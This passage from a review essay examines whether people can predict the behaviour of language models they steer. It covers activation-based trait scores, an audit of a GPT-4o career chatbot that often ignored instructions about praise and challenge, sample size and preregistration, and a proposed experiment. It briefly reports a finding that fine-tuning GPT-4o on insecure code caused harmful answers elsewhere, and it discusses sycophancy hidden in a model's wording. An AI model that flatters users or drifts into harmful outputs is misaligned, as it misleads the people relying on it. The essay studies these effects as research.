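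Bo and colleagues used the same kind of direction to push a chatbot's recommendations towards luxury or economy. Karny and colleagues measured the activations without changing them.

To check the scores, the researchers had Haiku write prompts that expressed each trait at five different levels. The level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in scores for five scales, 56% to 57% for encouragement and sycophancy, and 34% for hallucination. The apparent overestimate of "factual" was therefore measured on the least reliable scale.

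### Why an error against a score may not be an error about behaviour

The software calculated each score before the user had typed anything to the chatbot, so the scores are forecasts too. A gap between a participant's forecast and the software's doesn't show which was closer to what the chatbot later did. The check with Haiku's prompts doesn't settle this, because it compared the scores with the instructions in the prompts and not with the chatbot's replies.

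The ratings and the scores also use different units. A rating of 8 out of 10 for empathy becomes 0.6, because 8 is three-fifths of the way from the midpoint to the end of the scale. A score of 0.6 means the activations pointed towards empathy 60% as strongly as those of the most extreme test prompt. Participants couldn't have known about that test prompt, so someone could predict the replies correctly and still appear to overestimate their empathy. Correlations don't depend on the units, so the evidence that people could rank prompts is stronger than the evidence for the eleven errors.

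Karny and colleagues also noticed that shorter prompts got more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning. A participant who described a kind, patient listener in eight sentences might get a lower empathy score than one who did so in two, and so seem to have expected too much empathy. Prompt length can't explain every error, since people expected less seriousness than the scores indicated. The researchers also suspect that the rating scale, with only five steps on each side of the midpoint, made predictions look more extreme than they were.

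Asking people to predict the model's actual outputs could avoid these problems. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) uses the term "simulatability" for how well people can predict a model's outputs from its explanations. The paper's stricter version tests people on inputs other than the one the model explained.

People can do badly on this kind of test too. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants edited texts, saw how a classifier's output changed, and then predicted its output on new texts. They did only slightly better than random guessing, and explanations of the classifier's decisions didn't help. Although participants weren't writing instructions for the classifier, the result makes it less likely that the activation scores alone account for people's poor predictions.

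### Effects of displaying the scores

After making their predictions, 42 of the 80 participants saw their chatbot's scores in a circular diagram, where longer wedges meant stronger traits. The other 38 saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone then had ten minutes to chat with the bot and could change the prompt.

People who saw the diagram rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 on average and their wish to use it again at 6.05. They also trusted their chatbot more at the end than the other group did (5.60 vs. 5.13 on average). But they wrote about the same number of different prompts (1.64 vs. 1.58), their final chatbots had similar scores, and they were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour.

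The evidence that the diagram raised trust is weak. The difference in final trust was only just significant (p = 0.042), and it was the only significant result among ten comparisons. The increase in trust over the conversation didn't differ significantly between the groups. If the effect is real, it isn't necessarily good, because people would be trusting the chatbots more even though the chatbots were no different.

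Participants may have seen little reason to revise because both groups rated their success in creating the character they wanted at about 6 out of 7. Some wanted more than ten minutes, and one person who saw the diagram found it "hard to do small tweaks" because a change in the prompt altered the whole character. Participants didn't predict the traits a second time, so we can't tell from this experiment whether seeing the scores made them better at predicting.

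### Following the scores through a conversation

A chatbot's behaviour can change during a conversation, which a score for the prompt alone can't capture. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) therefore recalculated the scores after every message. They used a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and six scales, including empathy, sycophancy and romantic behaviour.

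The 246 participants read two prompts supplied by the researchers, one in each of two sessions, rather than writing their own. One prompt described an assistant that always obeys the user, and the other a bold, independent AI willing to play any character. Predicting from someone else's prompt could be harder than from one's own, because the reader doesn't know what the writer had in mind. It could also be easier, because the reader has no hopes for the chatbot that might distort the prediction.

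In each session, participants read the prompt, predicted the six traits, chatted for ten minutes and then rated the traits again. Nobody saw any scores in the first session. For the second, the researchers assigned participants at random to three groups:

- 81 people again saw no scores.
- 85 people saw a diagram of the scores for the prompt, which stayed the same throughout the conversation.
- 80 people saw a diagram that changed after every message, along with a history of the scores and a notice pointing out the largest change.

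The researchers combined the six gaps between a person's ratings and the scores into one number, the root mean squared error:

error = √((gap₁² + gap₂² + … + gap₆²) / 6)

Ratings and scores both run from −1 to 1. The error is 0.6 if all six gaps are 0.6, but also if five are 0.2 and the sixth is 1.4, even though the average gap is then only 0.4. Squaring the gaps gives one large mistake more weight than several small ones, which is sensible if the large mistake is failing to expect toxicity.

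The average errors in the first session were:

| | Assistant prompt | Role-play prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction before chatting, against the score for the prompt | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Rating after chatting, against the average score in the conversation | 0.64 | 0.69 |

An error of 0.6 to 0.7 is hard to judge without a baseline. Someone who put every rating at the midpoint would have an error equal to the scores' typical distance from the midpoint. If that distance were usually around 0.5, this person would have a smaller error than the average participant without reading the prompt. Karny and colleagues don't report this baseline.

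The errors were larger after people had talked to the chatbot. The researchers conclude that reading a model's replies doesn't help people understand its underlying behaviour. But the participants had just read those replies for ten minutes, and their ratings may have described the replies well. If so, the larger errors would show that the scores differ from what a reader sees.

In one conversation, a participant asked the role-play chatbot for advice on making friends and getting into audiobook narration. They found it "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy, but the empathy score was negative after every message and averaged −0.38. The researchers treat this as a large error by the participant, but acknowledge that the replies read as supportive "on the surface". If Nora's model wrote courteous replies despite a negative courtesy score, her commenters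 would still receive courteous replies.

Karny and colleagues prefer activations because a model might favour a user's opinions over the facts without this being obvious in its wording, and a score could reveal what a reader would miss. That argument is more convincing for sycophancy than for empathy, which people can judge from a reply. The researchers found that the scores rose and fell with the level of a trait that a prompt called for, and this relationship was much stronger than in the first study. But as before, they checked the scores against prompts, not against people's judgements of the replies.

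In the second session, people who saw either diagram made smaller errors than those who saw none. The difference was largest for predictions made before the conversation (0.49 standard deviations), but these participants could partly copy the diagram, which was beside the rating form. The researchers describe this part as mainly a comprehension check. After the conversation, the difference was 0.36 standard deviations. The changing diagram did better than the fixed one by 0.32, but only when the researchers used the average score as the reference. The benefit came mostly from the role-play prompt.

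These effects are small in the original units. If errors varied as much between people as they had in the first session, an effect of 0.36 standard deviations would reduce an error of roughly 0.65 by about 0.06. The paper also reports an average error of 0.33 for the two groups with diagrams, which is hard to reconcile with such a small effect.

People who saw no scores became more confident in their ability to predict the chatbot, by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale, but their predictions became no more accurate. Confidence didn't rise in the groups that saw diagrams. Trust also rose only among people who saw no scores. In the first study, however, the people who saw the diagram ended with more trust, so the two studies are inconsistent on how such displays affect trust.

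### Whether models follow the instructions at all

Someone who predicts a chatbot's behaviour from its prompt usually assumes that the model will follow the prompt. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, manuscript for a 2027 conference) tested this assumption on 17,930 messages between 185 people and a GPT-4o chatbot. The chatbot had guided them through four sessions of career reflection in a randomised trial.

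The trial's researchers wrote the prompts themselves, so the study concerns instructions written by subject specialists, not ordinary users. They used one prompt with students and, after some students found the chatbot repetitive, wrote another for a larger national sample. The same model therefore held the same kinds of conversation under two sets of rules.

Nepal and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. A countable rule sets a target that anyone can check in the output, such as a maximum length. A dispositional rule describes a manner, such as being warm or gently challenging. The table shows how often the chatbot's messages had certain features under each prompt, with the relevant instruction in brackets:

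| Feature of the message | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No more than two sentences | 24% (be concise) | 72% (write 1–2 sentences) |
| More than one question | 39% (ask one at a time) | 42% (no rule) |
| Praise or reassurance | 84% (don't overdo it) | 52% (don't give it automatically) |
| A challenge to the user's thinking | 1.1% (no rule) | 1.2% (challenge gently) |

The length limit mostly worked, although compliance fell from 82% early in a session to 62% after the fifteenth turn. The chatbot used its scripted ending in 98% of sessions under the second prompt. The instruction to challenge people seems to have had no effect. More than half of the participants in the national sample finished all their sessions without being challenged.

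The instruction about praise also failed, at least in part. Even excluding brief openers such as "Great", the chatbot praised people in about a third of its messages. It did so about as often when they were exploring options as when they were describing a setback or typing a very short answer, which is close to the automatic praise that the prompt had prohibited.

Even rules that could be checked by counting didn't always work. The chatbot regularly broke the rule to ask one question at a time. The first prompt also required at least fifteen responses from the user in each session, but only 7% of sessions reached that number, though this may be partly because some users quit early.

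The boundary between the two kinds of rule is also less clear than the paper's conclusions suggest. Nepal and colleagues treat advice as countable and praise as dispositional, but they had annotators identify both by judging each message. Praise fell considerably under the firmer second prompt, so a rule about manner may have had some effect. However, the two groups of users were different, so the change in wording may not be the cause.

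The finding about challenges depends on a judgement that coders found difficult. Two coders independently labelled 100 of the chatbot's messages, and their agreement on challenges was low (kappa = 0.34). A message counted as a challenge only if the chatbot raised a doubt that the user hadn't mentioned, and it wasn't always clear who had raised it first. Kappa also tends to be low for rare categories, even when coders agree on most cases. Going by the published figures, the coders disagreed on seven messages and both saw a challenge in only about two.

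Claude Sonnet 5 then labelled the full set of messages for challenges. Its labels matched the human labels well (a kappa of 0.85), but the comparison covered only messages on which the two coders had agreed, which leaves out the hard cases. The true rate of challenges could therefore be several times higher than 1.2%. Counting all seven disputed messages as challenges would still put the rate in the sample at only about 9%, even though the prompt listed challenges among its main goals.

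The audit didn't collect predictions of these rates. But Nepal and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on the trial, write that the rates of praise and challenge didn't match their expectations. So people who had carefully written or studied a prompt were surprised by what the model did with it. Testing the chatbot once or twice might not have helped them predict the rates, because praise ranged from 24% of messages for one participant to 73% for another.

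A model can also follow an instruction and produce an effect that the people who wrote the instruction didn't foresee. The prompts directed the chatbot to get people to settle on one goal or plan. When someone hesitated, the chatbot almost always asked again, and the commitments people made after a second request were the least certain. In the national sample, people who received more requests to decide ended with more doubts about their careers, after adjusting for their earlier doubts. The requests may not have caused the doubt, since undecided people would receive more of them. Still, someone who correctly predicted that the chatbot would press for decisions might not have predicted the added doubts.

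Nepal and colleagues recommend rewriting dispositional rules so that people can check whether a model follows them. For example, "Do not be overly agreeable" might become "no more than one phrase of praise per reply, and none in a reply that asks for a decision." They haven't tested whether models follow the new versions better, but violations would at least be easy to notice.

Nora could replace "be a little dry" with "use no exclamation marks and no more than three sentences". She could check a hundred replies against these rules in a few minutes and would have a better idea of what to expect from the next hundred. But a reply can obey both rules and still be warm and gushing, so the new rules might make the replies easier to predict but less like what she wanted. She could also keep the original instruction and read some replies for tone.

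These results come from GPT-4o in 2025, and newer models may follow rules about manner more closely. The researchers suspect the difference between the two kinds of rule will persist, because companies train and test models on instructions that software can score.

### Foresight after steering by examples

All of these experiments used written instructions. I found no study in which people steered a model with labels, demonstrations or edits and then predicted what it would do, although one may exist. The closest is Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, in which people couldn't reliably tell whether their example choices or their written prompt had made an AI system more accurate. It tested whether people knew which method worked better for them, but not whether they could predict a particular decision.

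There are plausible arguments on both sides. Nora can reread a rule, but she can't tell from a set of labels whether the model has learned to "reject insults" or "reject swearing". Retraining on examples can also have effects far outside the task. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes how training GPT-4o only on insecure computer code led it to give harmful responses to prompts unrelated to programming. Someone looking at those examples probably wouldn't have expected this, but the finding is about the model, not people's predictions. On the other hand, a readable rule may give its author false confidence. Some people who described valid email addresses later broke their own rules, and the designers of the chatbot for cooks often assumed that an instruction worked after seeing it work once.

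A fairly simple experiment could compare rules and examples directly. One group would steer a comment filter by writing rules and another by labelling comments. The same language model would receive the rules or the labels in its prompt. Both groups would then predict the filter's verdict on new comments before seeing it, and say what verdict they wanted. The most informative comments would be those where the filter's verdict differs from the one the participant wanted, because participants could predict the other verdicts by giving their own opinion.

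## How sample size, confounds and preregistration limit the findings

An experiment on rules, examples and foresight would need enough participants to detect a realistic difference. Many studies of steering have been too small to do this, and only some researchers published their plans in advance.

| Study | Participants | What they compared | Time or amount | Model | What counted as right | Preregistration |
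|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 37 non-programmers, mostly undergraduates | Labels, keyword rules and prompts (everyone tried all three) | 15 minutes per tool | Naive Bayes, phrase matching, GPT-4 | Own labels on 100 comments | None found |
| Li and colleagues | 388 people, mostly recruited online | Six methods (one each) | 5 minutes | GPT-4 | Own answers to 16, 28 or 54 cases | Yes |
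| Shaikh and colleagues | 16 people, many of them doctoral students | Demonstrations, prompts and no steering (everyone judged all) | Four demonstrations | GPT-4, Mistral 7B | Own blind choices between emails | None found |
| Bo and colleagues | 14 people | Four chatbots (everyone tried all) | About five turns each | Gemma 2 9B | Own stated preference | None found |
| Petridis and colleagues | 14 technology professionals | Full and reduced tool (everyone tried both) | 20 minutes per tool | Not named | No test; self-ratings | None found |
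| Karny and colleagues (2025) | 80 people recruited online | Diagram or no diagram (one each) | 10 minutes of chat | Llama 3.2 3B | Activation scores | None found |
| Ellis and Huang | 267 people | Choices and a prompt (everyone gave both) | 13 choices, one prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | Own decisions on 13 new pairs | Yes |

A study marked "None found" may still have a preregistration. Bo and colleagues call their study exploratory, so they may have had no firm hypotheses to register.

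### The smallest difference a study can detect

A study can detect a difference more easily when the difference is large compared with the variation between people. Researchers often express this as a standardised difference, the average difference divided by a standard deviation (a measure of spread). When everyone tries both methods, the data are paired, and the divisor is the standard deviation of the differences between each person's two scores. With two separate groups, it's the standard deviation of the scores within a group.

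By convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. The observed difference then has to be about 1.96 standard errors, where a standard error is the typical distance between a study's estimate and the true value. If the true difference were exactly that large, about half of all studies would still miss it. For 80% of studies to detect it, it has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. This gives two formulas:

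paired data: smallest detectable difference = 2.8 / √n

two groups of n people: smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × √(2 / n)

| Sample | Smallest detectable difference | Similar to |
|---|---|---|
| 14 people, paired | 0.75 | Petridis and colleagues, Bo and colleagues |
| 37 people, paired | 0.46 | Wang and colleagues |
| Two groups of 25 | 0.79 | Li and colleagues |
| Groups of 42 and 38 | 0.63 | Karny and colleagues |

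The formulas are slightly optimistic for small samples, and the true figure for 14 people is about 0.8.

A standardised difference of 0.75 is large. If the differences between people's results with the two methods follow a bell curve, about 77% of people do better with one method than with the other. A method that helped 60% of people would still be worth knowing about, but a study of 14 people would detect that benefit only about 15% of the time.

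Small studies can detect very large effects. People wrote more principles with the full version of ConstitutionMaker, and the test statistic that Petridis and colleagues report implies a standardised difference of about 1.3. But when the true effect is modest, a small study yields a significant result only if it overestimates the effect. With 14 people, an observed standardised difference has to reach about 0.58 to be significant. If the true difference is 0.3, any significant result in the right direction will be nearly twice the true size or larger.

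A study can also look larger than it is when each participant makes many judgements. Shaikh and colleagues collected 320 comparisons from only 16 people, and one person's choices tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between each person's 20 choices were only 0.1, the 320 comparisons would carry about as much information as 320 / (1 + 19 × 0.1) ≈ 110 independent ones.

### What a null result means

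A difference that isn't significant may still be large, but the standard errors in the filter study show which of its null results are informative. Prompting and labelling differed in accuracy by 0.003, with a standard error of 0.019. The data are therefore compatible with a true difference of up to about four comments in 100 in either direction, which is good evidence that the two tools were about equally accurate under the study's conditions.

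The result for precision is much less clear. Prompting scored 0.074 higher than labelling, with a standard error of 0.040, so the true difference could be anywhere from about zero to 0.15. Keyword rules had a significant advantage over labelling, but it was only 0.023 larger than prompting's, so these results don't establish that only keyword rules are more precise than labelling.

The study by Karny and colleagues may also have missed some effects of showing people a diagram of a chatbot's character. People who saw the diagram wrote more versions of their prompt by 0.06 standard deviations, but with 80 participants, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 fewer to 0.5 more. The only significant difference was in trust, at 0.46 standard deviations. Even if that is the true value, a second study of the same size would find a significant difference only about half the time.

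Wang and colleagues calculated in advance that they needed 28 participants for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with "an effect size of 0.25" in precision. This seems inconsistent with the formula for paired data, under which 28 participants are enough to detect an effect size of 0.53, and detecting 0.25 would take about 126.

The two figures probably use different scales. Wang and colleagues don't name their measure of effect size, but they used the program G\*Power, which normally uses Cohen's f when comparing three conditions. Cohen's f is the standard deviation of the three averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores within a condition. If one tool differs from two equal ones, an f of 0.25 means a gap of 0.53 standard deviations. If a person's scores correlate at 0.5, as the program usually assumes, the gap is also 0.53 on the paired scale, so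 the two calculations agree.

The filter study had 37 participants, enough to detect a medium-sized effect on precision, but the power calculation doesn't guarantee 80% power for every pair of tools or for other measures. The participants also weren't entirely independent. Thirteen took part individually, while the other 24 attended seven workshops, and everyone in the same workshop used the tools in the same order. The study therefore had only 20 separately assigned orders, although the researchers found no significant effect of order.

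### Problems that more participants would not solve

A larger sample would not fix two problems with the filter study. Labels and prompts went to different learners, and the researchers tested each participant's successive filters on the same 100 comments. After 15 minutes with a tool, participants spent three minutes examining how their filter had handled those comments, and they explained two of its mistakes. They therefore built the next filter after seeing results from the test set.

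The second and third filters therefore didn't have a true held-out test. Someone who noticed that the first filter had missed an insult could name it in the next prompt or keyword list. The random order spread this advantage across the tools, but not necessarily evenly, because people using the labelling tool could only label the comments it showed them. This may have slightly favoured prompts and keyword rules.

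People's standards can also change as they see more cases. Wang and colleagues asked participants to revise their earlier labels if their criteria changed during labelling, but acknowledge that building the filters may have changed those criteria again. Suppose 10% of Nora's test labels, scattered at random, no longer match her views. A filter that matches her current views 85% of the time would then score 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.78, and one that matches them 75% of the time would score 0.70, so the gap would shrink from ten points to eight. If her standards have instead moved towards one filter's classifications, the change could favour that filter over the others.

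The choice of test cases also limits the findings. All the comments in the filter study came from three videos about gun control on one left-leaning news channel. Wang and colleagues selected them so that an automated rating would classify nearly half as toxic, and participants considered 35% unwanted on average. Unwanted comments are probably less common on most comment pages, and precision depends heavily on how common they are.

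Nora's filter from the first section removes 60% of unwanted comments and about 14% of the ones she wants to publish. When 35 in 100 comments are unwanted, its precision is 0.70. If only five in 100 were unwanted, the same filter would remove three of those and about 13 wanted ones, so its precision would drop to 0.19.

Li and colleagues chose the test articles and wrote the cases about bread and email addresses themselves. People who write test cases tend to think of unusual ones, which may favour a model that asks about unusual cases over a written prompt that covers the common ones.

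Test cases need to divide people, since a model could predict unanimous opinions without any steering. Li and colleagues checked this using entropy, which is 0 bits when everyone gives the same answer and 1 bit when people split evenly. Their questions averaged 0.77 bits, which corresponds to about 77% of people agreeing on an answer. For half of the comments in the filter study, no more than 75% of participants agreed on how to treat the comment. Both studies therefore tested cases on which people differed.

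It's sometimes unclear whose preferences the model was supposed to fit. Petridis and colleagues asked participants to pretend to be designers improving a chatbot for its users. Wang and colleagues asked theirs to imagine that their own videos on gun control had gone viral. People can play such roles sincerely, but they won't have to live with the result, whereas Nora would find out within a week if her filter was removing her favourite critic.

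Satisfaction is an even less reliable measure of fit when people know which tool they're rating. Participants in the ConstitutionMaker study could easily see which version had more features, and some may have rated it higher because it looked more impressive or because they wanted to be polite. Shaikh and colleagues reduced this problem by using blind comparisons.

The participants also differ from the general public, which could skew the results in different directions. Those in the email and ConstitutionMaker studies had experience with prompts, which probably made written instructions look better than they would with most people. The filter study excluded programmers, but most of its participants were students at two American universities, and only nine of the 37 said they rarely used generative AI. Li and colleagues recruited more widely, but all their participants were English speakers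 from the United States, and they added computer science students for the email-address task.

Several of the models are also out of date. Li and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, and the filter study used one from November 2023. Li and colleagues warn that others may not be able to reproduce their work once such versions are retired. Rerunning saved prompts on a newer model can't show what people would have written if they had seen that model's replies.

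### What preregistration prevents

Karny and colleagues made ten comparisons, and only the one for final trust was significant. If the comparisons were independent and there were no real differences, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The measures overlap, so 40% isn't the exact risk, but the result would be more convincing if they had named final trust as their main measure in advance.

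Researchers can also stop collecting data when the results look favorable. If they test after each of five equal batches and stop as soon as a result is significant, the risk of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%. A preregistered sample size prevents this, unless the researchers openly depart from it.

Preregistration also matters for excluding participants. Gröner and Chiou had sensible reasons for leaving out more than half of the people who finished their editing experiment, but with so many exclusions, a slightly different rule could change the result. Registering the rule in advance shows that the researchers didn't choose it for its effect on the result.

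Researchers can still change a preregistered plan that turns out badly. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* replaced its registered measure of edit distance, for example, but readers know that the new measure came later and can treat it with more caution.

Researchers can preregister a weak design and follow it perfectly. Li and colleagues preregistered their study, but its main score rewarded confidence. Ellis and Huang preregistered theirs too, but tested mostly on lotteries that resembled the earlier ones. A registration can also be vague, so readers have to compare it with the paper.

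Exploratory studies can find behavior for later studies to test. Wang and colleagues watched people paste misjudged comments into their prompts, a behavior they probably couldn't have thought to preregister. A later study can preregister a test of whether pasting such comments improves the filter.

### A design for comparing rules, examples and ratings

The following experiment is this reference's own proposal, and nobody appears to have run it. It would use written replies because on a yes-or-no task, a thumbs down gives the same information as a label. Participants would be people who already answer messages from the public, such as shopkeepers and club secretaries.

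1. Each person supplies 40 real messages with the names removed. Software picks 20 at random for steering and keeps the other 20 for the test.
2. Everyone judges ten sample replies as ones they would or wouldn't send. They judge the same ten again at the end, which shows whether their standards have changed.
3. The researchers assign people at random to one of three groups. For 15 minutes, including waiting time, one group writes rules, one writes demonstrations, and one chooses between pairs of the model's replies. The software puts all three kinds of input into the prompt of the same openly available model. Everyone can check how the model currently answers the 20 steering messages, and afterwards everyone answers the same question about mental demand.
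4. For each test message, participants say whether they want the reply to apologise, to give a reason and to exceed two sentences. They then predict whether it will do each of these things. They haven't yet seen any replies to these messages.
5. They then read one reply from the steered model and one from the same model without steering, in random order and without being told which is which. For each, they say whether they would send it unchanged.

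Fit is the share of steered replies that a person would send, minus the share of unsteered replies she would send. Foresight is the share of her predictions that are correct, minus the share that would have been correct if she had always predicted what she wanted.

The sample size depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. A reasonable choice is 0.4 standard deviations, which means that a random person using the better method would outscore a random person using the worse one about 61% of the time. Rearranging the formula for two groups gives:

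n = 2 × (2.8 / 0.4)² = 98 people per group

Comparing three groups in pairs takes three tests, so each test needs a stricter threshold of 5% / 3, or about 1.7%, to keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5%. This raises the multiplier in the sample-size formula from 2.8 to about 3.24, and the sample to about 131 people per group, or 393 in total. If two methods then had the same average score, the result would rule out a true difference larger than about 0.3 standard deviations.

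The researchers would preregister these numbers, the rules for excluding people, and the choice of fit as the main measure. They would need a separate experiment to test retraining, which may make better use of demonstrations than a prompt does. If each session took an hour and paid $12, the average hourly rate in the study by Li and colleagues, paying the participants would cost about $4,700.
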